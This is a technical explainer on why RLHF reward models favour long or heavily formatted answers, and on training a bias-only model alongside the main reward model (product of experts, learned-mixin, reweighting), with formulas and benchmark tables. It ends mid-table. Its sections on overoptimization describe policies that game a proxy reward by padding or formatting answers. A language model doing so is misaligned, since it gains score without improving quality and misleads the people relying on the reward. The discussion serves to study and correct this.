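# Using a bias-only model to stop reward models from rewarding length and style

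## Reward models and their preference for long or heavily formatted answers

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score that estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers use it late in the training of a language model, in a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the language model until its answers score higher. In mathematics and programming, a rule can often replace the reward model, because a program can compare a result with the known solution or run the code against tests. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences, so reward models are still used for much of what a program cannot check.

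Many reward models give higher scores to answers that are longer or have more lists and bold text, even when the content is no better. A language model trained on these scores becomes wordy. One remedy is to train the reward model alongside a small second model whose only input is these surface features.

### Learning a score from pairs

The training data are comparisons. Each consists of a prompt x and two answers, of which an annotator (a person or another language model) has chosen one. No annotator writes down a score. The model has to infer scores that make the recorded choices likely, and the usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

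P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here r is the score and σ is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the model gives the chosen answer a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7. The difference, 0.5, is the logit, the raw number that goes into the sigmoid, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62. The loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the loss would have been 0.97. A training step changes the model's parameters so that the difference grows. At a difference of 1.0, the probability would be 0.73 and the loss 0.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability, here 0.38, so a pair that the model already predicts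 correctly with confidence barely changes the parameters. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

### Length as a shortcut cue

This loss has no term for quality, so a reward model can lower it by using anything in the text that helps predict the choice. That includes shortcut cues, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not the reason for it. The idea comes from language-understanding tasks, where a model that must decide whether one sentence follows from another can often guess correctly from the words they share.

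In preference data, length is the best-known cue to which answer the annotator chose. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often always picking the longer answer matches the recorded choice in three public datasets. It matches in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to open questions), 59.6% in Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as the judgement) and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic dialogues). These majorities are modest, but large enough to lower the loss. On Stack, a score based only on which answer is longer could reduce the average loss from 0.693, the value when both answers are given equal probability, to about 0.675.

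Length is a less clear-cut case than word overlap. An annotator may choose the longer answer because it explains a step that the shorter one omits, and Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be legitimate to optimise for that reason. It becomes a problem when the score rises with length but the content gets no better. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by requiring a reward model to score a correct answer above a subtly wrong one while the style of each varies between concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence on Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it false, and 4.66 to the false sentence with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. By the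 Bradley–Terry formula, that is a 54% preference for the longer false sentence over the correct one.

Reward models also favour heavy formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) finds that human evaluators, GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models are strongly biased towards lists, links, bold text and emojis. It also finds that a reward model can acquire a significant format bias even when biased examples make up less than 1% of the data. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists suspected sources of bias, including characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, the double asterisks that produce bold type, and word overlap, all of which can be counted with a few lines of code.

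### Why optimisation enlarges a small bias

The language model that developers train against the score goes by the name of policy. The simplest way to optimise its output is best-of-N: the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Since a reward model is reliable only for text somewhat like its training data, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy:

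objective = r(x, y) − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Best-of-N also moves the distribution, by a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.2 for N = 64.

A made-up example shows what either procedure does to a bias. Suppose the quality of answers to a prompt varies with a standard deviation of one point of score. Their length varies independently, with a standard deviation of 100 words, and every 100 words add half a point. Between two equally good answers that differ by 100 words, the reward model prefers the longer one 62% of the time (the logit of 0.5 from above). Even this modest preference makes length account for a fifth of the variance of the score (0.25 out of 1.25) and, on average, a fifth of the score gained by selection.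 With N = 4 the winning answer is on average about 46 words longer than a typical one, and with N = 64 about 105 words longer. Reinforcement learning can go further. If lengths follow a bell curve, the policy that maximises the objective writes answers 50/λ words longer than before, so halving the penalty doubles the excess. Real policies can also change some features more easily than others. *From Lists to Emojis* notes that changing the format of an answer is usually easier than improving its quality.

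Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived this proportional split for a score that equals the true reward plus independent noise. They then ran experiments with a large reward model in place of the human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised a policy against the smaller models. The judge's score of the answers first rose and then fell. Independent, well-behaved noise would only slow the rise, so some of the smaller models' errors must make the answers worse as optimisation continues. One plausible candidate is padding that begins to spoil the answer. The KL penalty acted like early stopping in these runs and gave no extra true reward for a given amount of drift, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings.

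More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a similar set-up with a judge of 70 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and N up to 8,192. The best attainable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% over that range. The same judge supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so any preference it had for length counted as correct. Where human annotators prefer long answers, more of their labels would presumably teach the reward model that preference more precisely.

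### How much of the early gains came with length

Singhal and colleagues measured how much length contributed to reward gains in the RLHF of 2023. For each of three datasets, they trained a reward model and then optimised a seven-billion-parameter policy against it using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The average output grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. They then sorted the outputs into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin, where length could explain almost none of the difference. Gains within bins made up 2.0% of the total gain in score on WebGPT, 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack. The Stack figure probably makes the reward model look less biased towards length than it was, because the outputs there were already close to the length limit when training began.

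A second experiment replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an output came to a target length. The resulting policies beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may favour length themselves, so that bias could account for some of these wins. It cannot account for all of them, because picking the longest of eight outputs from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though those outputs were longer (141 tokens) than the length-trained policy's (118). Training for length under a KL penalty evidently changed other features of the outputs too.

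Such judges can be heavily biased. One GPT-4 model's win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether the prompt asked for concise or detailed answers. To address this, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the length-controlled win rate, a regression estimate of how often a model would beat a reference model if their answers were the same length.

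Singhal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the reward models. Among eight outputs for the same prompt, score and length correlated at 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. One remedy is to balance the data by dropping pairs until the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one at every difference in length. This brought the correlation to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack but left it at 0.62 on RLCD. It also lowered accuracy on all three, most severely on WebGPT, where the reward model fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. The smaller training set may explain some of that loss. The effect on the policies was also mixed. On Stack, the policy trained with balanced data wrote much shorter answers (148 tokens) and beat the ordinary one in 57% of comparisons, but on RLCD it won only 44%.

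### Newer models can err in the other direction

Reward models have improved a good deal since 2024. In the hard setting of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, the top-ranked model of that year got 46.6% right, below the 50% expected from random guessing. An eight-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained on 26 million curated pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2* reached 86.5%.

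Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested that model and four others for length bias in *One Bias After Another*. They had a language model attempt problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math questions, 100 times each. For each problem, they selected one correct and one incorrect answer, which averaged 171 and 184 words. The same language model then expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words, with instructions to keep the result. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often in both versions, but none of the five did.

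| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Change in points | Score–length correlation, RewardBench 2 | Score–length correlation within prompts, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.611 | 0.168 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.465 | 0.088 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.296 | 0.065 |
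| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.369 | −0.061 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.267 | 0.134 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, shows the classic bias toward longer answers. It cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones when they are about equally long, but it picks the correct one 84% of the time when that answer is padded. The four newer models show the opposite bias, and padding a correct answer makes them more likely to prefer a wrong one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data curated against verbosity, which can overcorrect. Some penalty for a solution stretched to nearly three times its length is defensible. They ask only that verbosity alone not make an incorrect answer win, not that models ignore length in general.

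Across the answers in RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, all five models in the table give higher scores to longer texts, including the four that penalise padding in the mathematics test. These findings are compatible because a raw correlation also reflects whatever accompanies length, such as fuller content or prompts that call for long answers, whereas the mathematics test holds the question and the correctness of the answer constant. The AllenAI model has a correlation of 0.369 on one benchmark and −0.061 on another, and loses 25 points to padding. A developer who saw only the 0.369 and subtracted a length penalty would push that model further towards short wrong answers. Developers therefore need to measure the sign of the bias before subtracting anything, using answers of equal quality and the kind of prompts for which the model will be used.

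### The idea of a bias-only model

Instead of setting a penalty by hand, developers can train a second, bias-only model to predict the annotator's choice from the suspect cues alone, such as the differences in length and in the number of bold phrases between two answers. While the main reward model trains, they add the two models' logits, an arrangement known as a product of experts, and fit the sum to the annotators' choices. The main model is updated only slightly where the cues already predict the choice, because little loss remains, and much more where the cues favor the rejected answer. After training, developers discard the bias-only model and use the main model's score by itself. The method works whether annotators prefer more or less of a cue, but it relies on the association between cue and choice in the training data, which may differ from the cue's effect when answers are equally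 good. If annotators chose longer answers because those answers were better, the bias-only model absorbs part of a preference that the reward model should keep.

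## How training alongside a bias-only model works

The method comes from natural language inference, also known as textual entailment. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral otherwise. Word overlap is a strong shortcut cue in this task. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail it, even though it contains the same words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) searched the MNLI training set for pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The label was entailment in 2,158 of these pairs and something else in 261, so a model that always answers "entailment" is right on 89% of them.

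The method tries to remove the relation between cue and label, which causes the problem. Deleting the cue from the input would not help, because a sentence without its words has no meaning left to judge. Similarly, a reward model cannot read an answer without taking in its length.

### Two stages of training

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) and *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) proposed the same procedure at about the same time. He, Zha and Wang called their version DRiFt, short for "debias by residual fitting".

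In the first stage, developers train the bias-only model to predict the label from the cue. For word overlap, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five inputs: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words appear in the premise, what percentage of them do, and two measures of how similar the two sentences' words are in meaning. They also made the classifier give neutral and contradiction equal probability, since overlap should only help distinguish entailment from the other two labels.

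In the second stage, they freeze the bias-only model and train the main model, which sees both sentences in full. If p(c) is the main model's probability for label c and b(c) the bias-only model's, the ensemble predicts

ensemble(c) = softmax[log p(c) + log b(c)]

The softmax exponentiates the summed log-probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, which is why the method is called a product of experts. He et al. add the raw logits instead, which gives the same result because a model's logits differ from its log-probabilities only by a constant that the softmax cancels. The loss is the negative logarithm of the ensemble's probability for the correct label. Training updates only the main model's parameters, and at test time the main model makes predictions without the bias-only model.

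### Why adding in training amounts to subtracting

Write f_s for the logits of the frozen bias-only model, f_d for those of the main model, and f* for those of the best possible predictor on the training data. He and colleagues define the target of training as

f*(x) = f_s(cue) + f_d(x)

The loss is lowest when the ensemble's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels for each input. A main model with no limits on what it can represent can always reach that point, whatever the bias-only model outputs, by supplying the difference:

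f_d(x) = f*(x) − f_s(cue)

*Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) states the same identity in probabilities. The optimal main model's prediction is proportional to P(c | x) / b(c), the full prediction divided by the bias-only prediction. This follows from algebra alone, so it holds even if the bias-only model is useless or the cue is a good reason for the label.

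Suppose the bias-only model matches the frequency McCoy and colleagues counted, so it gives every high-overlap pair probabilities of 0.89 for entailment and 0.055 each for neutral and contradiction. The table applies the identity to three such pairs, with invented values for the best full predictor. Each cell lists entailment, neutral and contradiction in that order.

| High-overlap pair | Best full predictor | Bias-only model | Main model alone |
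|---|---|---|---|
| Clear entailment | 0.97 / 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.89 / 0.055 / 0.055 | 0.67 / 0.22 / 0.11 |
| Judge and actor swapped | 0.04 / 0.80 / 0.16 | 0.89 / 0.055 / 0.055 | 0.003 / 0.83 / 0.17 |
| Doubtful entailment | 0.80 / 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.89 / 0.055 / 0.055 | 0.20 / 0.60 / 0.20 |

For the clear entailment, the divisions give 0.97/0.89 = 1.09, 0.02/0.055 = 0.36 and 0.01/0.055 = 0.18, which rescale to the values in the last column. The main model still predicts entailment, but with less confidence, because much of that confidence came from overlap.

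For the doubtful pair, entailment is 89% likely given overlap alone but only 80% likely given the whole input. The rest of the input therefore counts against entailment, and the main model answers "neutral", which is usually wrong on data like the training set. Xiong and colleagues prove that, with two labels, the main model disagrees with the full predictor exactly when the bias-only model gives the full predictor's answer a higher probability than the full predictor does. The subtraction itself therefore lowers accuracy somewhat on the original distribution, however well the training goes.

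Errors in the bias-only model also carry over to the main model. If the bias-only model gave entailment a probability of 0.97 on high-overlap pairs when the true frequency is 0.89, the division would overcorrect. For a pair with no other evidence, the main model would give entailment a probability of 0.11, when it should give each label one third. Xiong and colleagues prove that, beyond a certain threshold, accuracy on data without the bias falls steadily as this miscalibration grows. One of their remedies is temperature scaling, which divides the bias-only model's logits by a fitted number before the second stage. A divisor of about 1.5 would bring 0.97 back to 0.89.

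If the bias-only model predicted as well as the full predictor, the division would leave the same probability for every label and the main model would have nothing to learn. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) came close to this in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* when they replaced the bias-only model with a smaller general-purpose model. The main model always performed poorly, sometimes near chance, probably because the smaller model had learned much of the real task.

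Since the result is a difference, developers could also train an ordinary model and subtract the bias-only model's output afterwards. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) gives formulas for both methods using the simplest possible cue, how common each label is. One adds the logarithm of the label's frequency to the logits during training, and the other subtracts it from a finished model's logits. With unlimited data and capacity, both methods give the same result. In practice, an ordinary model may have relied on the cue so heavily that it never learned the harder features, so little remains after subtraction.

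### What the main model learns from each pair

The gradient shows how training gets to that difference. For a single pair, the derivative of the loss with respect to the main model's logit for label c is

ensemble(c) − 1 if c is the correct label, and ensemble(c) otherwise

In ordinary training, the gradient uses the main model's probability p(c) in place of ensemble(c). When the bias-only model is certain and right, the ensemble gives the correct label a probability near 1, so the gradient is close to zero. When the cue is uninformative, the bias-only model gives each of the three labels a probability of 1/3, so the ensemble equals the main model and the gradient is the same as in ordinary training. When the bias-only model is confident and wrong, the gradient is larger than in ordinary training.

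An untrained main model gives each label a probability of one third. In ordinary training, a high-overlap pair labelled entailment pushes the entailment logit up by 0.67, and one with another label pushes it down by 0.33. Since 89% of these pairs are entailments, the average push is 0.89 × 0.67 − 0.11 × 0.33, or about 0.56 upwards, and the model learns to associate overlap with entailment. With the bias-only model in the ensemble, the pushes become 0.11 up and 0.89 down, and their average is 0.89 × 0.11 − 0.11 × 0.89, which is zero. Overlap alone therefore no longer moves the main model, but any feature that separates the 2,158 entailment pairs from the 261 others still does.

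A pair drops out of the main model's training only when the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability close to 1. If that probability is 0.6, the untrained main model still receives a gradient of magnitude 0.4 on the correct label's logit, more than half of what it would receive without the bias-only model.

He and colleagues also write the method as ordinary training plus a regulariser. For each pair, the ensemble's log-likelihood equals the main model's log-likelihood plus a constant and the term

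R(x) = −log Σ_c b(c) · p(c)

Maximising R moves the main model's probability away from the labels that the bias-only model favours. On a pair where the bias-only model is certain and right, the gradient of R cancels the ordinary gradient. If a cue predicted every training label, this would happen on every pair and the main model would learn nothing. He et al. conclude that such a dataset needs additional or altered examples.

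### The independence assumption

Subtraction always yields the full prediction minus the cue's prediction. Whether that difference is the judgement one would make without the cue is a separate matter, and Clark and colleagues justify it with Bayes' rule. They split the input into the cue and the rest, where the rest stands for everything about the example except the cue:

1. p(c | x) = p(c | cue, rest)
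2. ∝ p(c | rest) · p(cue | c, rest)
3. = p(c | rest) · p(cue | c)
4. = p(c | rest) · p(c | cue) · p(cue) / p(c)
5. ∝ p(c | rest) · p(c | cue) / p(c)

Line 1 splits the input into two parts, the cue and the rest. Line 2 applies Bayes' rule with the rest held fixed and drops the denominator, which is the same for every label. Line 3 uses the assumption that, once the label is known, the rest of the input gives no further information about the cue. Line 4 applies Bayes' rule again, to p(cue | c), and line 5 drops p(cue), which does not depend on the label.

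If the bias-only model supplies p(c | cue) / p(c) and the ensemble learns p(c | x), the main model learns p(c | rest), the judgement without the cue. In practice, Clark and colleagues ignore the class prior p(c), the overall frequency of each label. This makes no difference in MNLI, where the three labels are equally common, and for visual questions they wanted to remove the prior anyway. Where one label is twice as common as another, ignoring the prior halves the more common label's odds in the main model. Their 2020 paper keeps the prior as a separate term, because otherwise both models would encode it and the ensemble would count it twice.

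The assumption in line 3 is the weak point. He et al. also make it when they divide the input into biased features and features with a stable relation to the label. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro et al. (2023) use the same training loss, which they call logit adjustment, and state the condition that p(c | x) / p(c | cue) must not depend on the cue. This means the rest of the input must be equally strong evidence for c whatever the cue's value.

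Word overlap violates the condition. McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of the 261 pairs in which overlap misleads have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". Overlap is little evidence of entailment in these pairs because of the negation, but the frozen bias-only model still gives entailment a probability of 89%. The main model has to offset that prediction for the ensemble to be right, so it gives entailment too low a probability when used without the bias-only model.

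Clark and colleagues built an artificial case to measure this. They put a token at the start of each hypothesis and a marker at the end. In 80% of examples, the marker was 0 and the token named the correct label with 90% probability. In the other 20%, the marker was 1 and the token was random. The bias-only model saw only the token. On examples with a random token, the main model gave the label named by the token a probability of 22.5% on average, while an unbiased model would give it 33%.

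The subtraction identity explains the direction of this error and predicts an opposite one elsewhere. The token is right 78.7% of the time over the whole training set, and a calibrated bias-only model subtracts that average in every case. If the sentences carried no information of their own, the main model would give the named label 6% where the token is random and 55% where it is usually right. The subtraction therefore removes too much of the bias in the first group and too little in the second. The same may well happen with length. If longer answers win when a user asks for an explanation but not when the question needs a yes or no, a bias-only model whose only input is length subtracts the same amount in both cases.

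### A learned weight for the bias-only model

To deal with dependence, Clark and colleagues let the main model scale the bias-only model's contribution separately for each example. They call this variant learned-mixin:

ensemble(c) = softmax[log p(c) + g(x) · log b(c)]

g(x) = softplus(w · h(x)), where softplus(z) = log(1 + exp(z))

Here h(x) is the main model's last hidden layer and w is a vector that the model learns along with its other parameters. The softplus keeps the gate g from going negative, since a negative g would reverse the bias. The formula reduces to the plain product when g = 1 and to ordinary training when g = 0. At g = 0.5, the bias-only model's probability of 0.89 for entailment shrinks to an effective 0.67.

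In the artificial case, the gate worked as intended. Its value, g, averaged 0.00 on examples with a random token and 1.91 on the others. The main model gave the label named by a random token 34.5% of the time, close to the 33% expected from an unbiased model. On a set of questions about images, g had a correlation of 0.77 with the bias-only model's expected accuracy.

The loss does not guarantee this, however. An unrestricted main model can make up for any value of g by learning the full prediction minus g times the bias-only logits. The ensemble's predictions, and so the loss, are then the same for g = 0 as for g = 1, but at g = 0 the main model contains the whole bias. Xiong and colleagues note that learned-mixin does not satisfy the subtraction identity. The final value of the gate g depends on what is easiest for the main model to learn, and in a reading comprehension test it fell to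 an average of 0.13.

Clark and colleagues therefore add an entropy penalty to the loss:

R = λ · H(softmax[g(x) · log b(c)])

Entropy, H, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For a high-overlap pair, the three labels are equally likely when the gate is closed, and H is 1.10. H falls to 0.42 at g = 1 and 0.05 at g = 2, so penalising it pushes the gate open.

A larger g always lowers the entropy, so the penalty keeps pushing g up without a natural limit. In the reading-comprehension test, the average gate rose from 0.13 to 5.16. Clark and colleagues attribute the high values to a very weak bias-only model, whose small differences needed scaling up. With a well-calibrated model, a gate of 5 would subtract the bias five times over. The strength λ therefore has to be tuned for each dataset, and Clark and colleagues used values from 0.005 to 2.0. They chose these values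 on the test sets themselves because they had no other data with a similar shift, which makes this variant's results look better than they are.

### Weighting examples instead of adding logits

A simpler approach changes how much each example counts in training and leaves the main model's predictions alone. Clark and colleagues used this as a baseline, giving each example a weight of 1 − b(y), where y is the correct label. A high-overlap pair labelled entailment gets a weight of 0.11, and one labelled neutral gets 0.945.

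Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, generalise this to the debiased focal loss:

loss = −(1 − b(y))^γ · log p(y)

At γ = 0 this is the ordinary loss, and at γ = 1 it is Clark and colleagues' baseline. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use γ = 2, which makes the contrast between easy and hard examples much sharper. Xiong and colleagues describe another option, inverse reweighting, which uses a weight of 1/b(y) and has the same optimum as the product of experts.

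These formulas look similar but remove different amounts of bias. The next table shows the probability of entailment that a main model would learn under each formula for high-overlap pairs, if nothing else in the input were informative. The figures follow from the formulas and the 89% frequency. When the labels are equally common, a model that ignored overlap would give entailment a probability of 33%.

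| Training method | Weight if the label is entailment | Weight if it is neutral or contradiction | Entailment, main model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 89% |
| Product of experts | none | none | 33% |
| Inverse reweighting, 1/b(y) | 1.12 | 18.2 | 33% |
| Reweighting, 1 − b(y) | 0.11 | 0.945 | 49% |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.012 | 0.893 | 10% |

With three labels, weighting examples by 1 − b(y) leaves part of the bias in place. The debiased focal loss at its default setting, γ = 2, reverses the bias, so high overlap would count as evidence against entailment. With two labels, as in a choice between two answers, weighting by 1 − b(y) has the same optimum as the product of experts, but the focal loss with γ = 2 still overcorrects.

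Reweighting also works badly when the cue rules out a label without pointing to the right one. Clark and colleagues tested a token that matched the correct label only 3% of the time. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% in almost every example, so nearly all the weights were equal and the results stayed close to the baseline. The product of experts did much better because it adjusts each label's logit separately. Inverse reweighting could in theory restore the balance, but the 3% of exceptions would then carry a third of the total weight, which makes training noisy. Tsirigotis and colleagues expect logit adjustment to work even when there are no exceptions to reweight, since it corrects the predictions rather than the mix of examples.

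Papers often blur the distinction between the two approaches. *UNMASK* (2026) describes product-of-experts methods as down-weighting examples that the bias-only model predicts confidently. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, does exactly this, weighting each example by 1 / (max b(c))^1.5, apart from a small constant. That weight depends on the bias-only model's confidence but not on whether its prediction was correct. All high-overlap pairs would get the same weight of 1.19, so 89% of them would still be entailments, and the association between overlap and entailment would remain. Comparing published results for "product of experts" therefore requires checking which loss each experiment used.

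### Joint training and several cues

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train both models at once, which avoids the inconvenience of training in two stages. In each step, the bias-only model learns from its own loss and the main model learns from the ensemble's loss. The two can share a sentence encoder, but the bias-only loss must not update it, or the encoder would learn to represent the cue more strongly. A likely drawback is that the main model can begin to learn the bias in the first steps, because an untrained bias-only model corrects nothing and leaves the main model's gradient almost the same as in ordinary training.

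Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also handle several cues by training a separate bias-only model for each and adding all their log-probabilities to the main model's. They avoid using a single model for all the cues because it could learn relations between them. But when cues overlap, separate models can count the same bias twice. If two models each gave high-overlap pairs an 89% probability of entailment because of the same words, the main model would overcorrect and put entailment at 3% where 33% is right. Length and the number of bullet points often rise together, so separate models for them could make a reward model overcorrect in the same way.

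Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues multiply the bias-only term by a constant α to vary how much the method removes. The main model then converges on the full prediction minus α times the bias-only logits. Unlike the gate in learned-mixin, α is the same for all examples, and training cannot drive it to zero. Setting α requires data from the intended use, and they chose a value for each target dataset using held-out examples.

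### Keeping the examples that the cue solves

All these variants learn little from examples that the bias-only model already predicts well. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect shrinks the training set, since a clear entailment with high overlap could also teach the main model something about meaning. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, respond with confidence regularisation. They first train a teacher, an ordinary model of the same design as the main model. They then flatten its predictions t(c) according to how well the cue predicts the correct label y, and train the main model to reproduce the result:

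target(c) ∝ t(c)^(1 − b(y))

For the clear entailment, a teacher's prediction of 0.97 / 0.02 / 0.01 becomes a target of about 0.44 / 0.29 / 0.27. The main model still learns that the label is entailment, but with much less confidence. Flattening never changes the order of the labels, so it avoids the reversal that the product of experts produced for the doubtful pair, but it also can't correct a teacher that has the order wrong. If the teacher wrongly predicts entailment for the pair with judge and actor swapped, b(y) is only 0.055, so the main model learns the mistake with almost all of the teacher's confidence.

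## Results on language benchmarks and known failures

Researchers test the method by training a model on data in which the cue predicts the label, then evaluating it on data in which the cue does not. Clark and colleagues did this in 2019 with three existing benchmarks and one of their own. Their largest main model was BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters.

- VQA-CP consists of questions about images, split so that the typical answers change between training and testing. After "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, reports that the top models of 2018 lost more than 20 points on it. The bias-only model saw only which of 65 types a question belonged to.
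- HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, consists of sentence pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Half of the pairs are entailments, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. The bias-only model used the five overlap features described earlier.
- Adversarial SQuAD adds a distractor sentence to each passage of a reading-comprehension test. The distractor resembles the question but does not answer it. The bias-only model rated sentences by the distinctive words they share with the question.
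- TriviaQA-CP, the new benchmark, keeps all questions about places (or, in a second version, people) out of the training set and tests on those. The bias-only model saw only what kind of thing each name in the passage refers to.

The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the two SQuAD columns, which give F1, a measure of how closely the predicted words match the correct answer. MNLI and SQuAD are the ordinary test data for the two models whose adversarial scores appear to the left of those columns.

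| Training method | VQA-CP | HANS (BERT) | MNLI (BERT) | Adversarial SQuAD | SQuAD | TriviaQA-CP, places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.18 | 62.40 | 84.24 | 42.54 | 80.61 | 41.23 |
| Reweighting | 40.06 | 69.19 | 83.54 | 41.55 | 80.59 | 40.14 |
| Product of experts | 39.93 | 67.92 | 82.97 | 47.17 | 78.63 | 44.42 |
| Learned-mixin | 48.69 | 64.00 | 84.29 | 42.25 | 80.39 | 41.15 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 52.05 | 66.15 | 83.97 | 51.84 | 75.94 | 47.77 |

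Learned-mixin with the entropy penalty scores best on three of the four benchmarks, helped by its tuning on the test sets. None of the other methods works on all four. The plain product gains almost five points on Adversarial SQuAD but less than one on VQA-CP, while learned-mixin without the penalty gains more than nine points on VQA-CP and nothing on Adversarial SQuAD. Simple reweighting scores best on HANS, although results there varied widely between training runs, and Clark and colleagues suspected that the ensembles made BERT less stable.

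The gate, which adjusts how strongly the bias-only model's prediction counts for each example, probably explains the gap on VQA-CP. For "How many" questions, the bias-only model gives 2 the highest probability. The gate was 5.61 for a training image with two animals and 0.17 for one with 17 birds, whereas the plain product uses the bias-only prediction at full strength for both.

The gain on Adversarial SQuAD came with a 4.7-point drop on ordinary SQuAD. It also relied on knowing how the test was made. The distractors never repeat a pronoun or number from the question, so Clark and colleagues made the bias-only model ignore pronouns and numbers. Without that adjustment, the best gain shrank from 9.3 points to 5.8. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) classes these distractor passages as unnatural and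 names the lack of public challenge sets as a main concern. Because there are so few, developers seldom have a second set to tune on.

### Better discrimination or just different guesses

A higher score on HANS could simply mean that the model answers "entailment" less often. To check this, He and colleagues reported F1 for each class, which combines the share of the class's examples that the model finds with how often the model is right when it predicts that class. A model that always answers "entailment" gets 66.7 for entailment and 0 for non-entailment.

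Ordinary BERT came close to that, scoring 67.2 for entailment and 7.8 for non-entailment on pairs that reorder the same words. Training with a bias-only model built on hand-picked overlap features raised these scores to 77.4 and 70.9. Both scores also rose on the other two kinds of pair in HANS, so BERT had become better at telling the classes apart. Deleting every training example that the bias-only model got right instead produced 10.0 for entailment and 66.0 for non-entailment, nearly the reverse of the original bias.

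The improvement did not carry over well to a second test of the same cue, which lowers word overlap by appending phrases such as "true is true". BERT's F1 for entailment on this test fell from 19.2 to 15.0 when it was trained with the same bias-only model. He et al. point out that the added phrases may disrupt a model in other ways, so the test does not isolate overlap as cleanly as HANS does.

### Overcorrection in a controlled experiment

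Artificial cues avoid this problem because the experimenter knows what the cue is. In the table below, "Dependent" is Clark and colleagues' artificial case from the previous section, in which a marker shows whether the token is reliable. "Indicator" is a simpler version with no marker, in which the token names the correct label 80% of the time. Clark and colleagues tested each main model twice, once with tokens as informative as in training and once with random ones. A model that ignores the token should score the same both times.

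| Training method | Indicator, informative token | Indicator, random token | Dependent, informative token | Dependent, random token |
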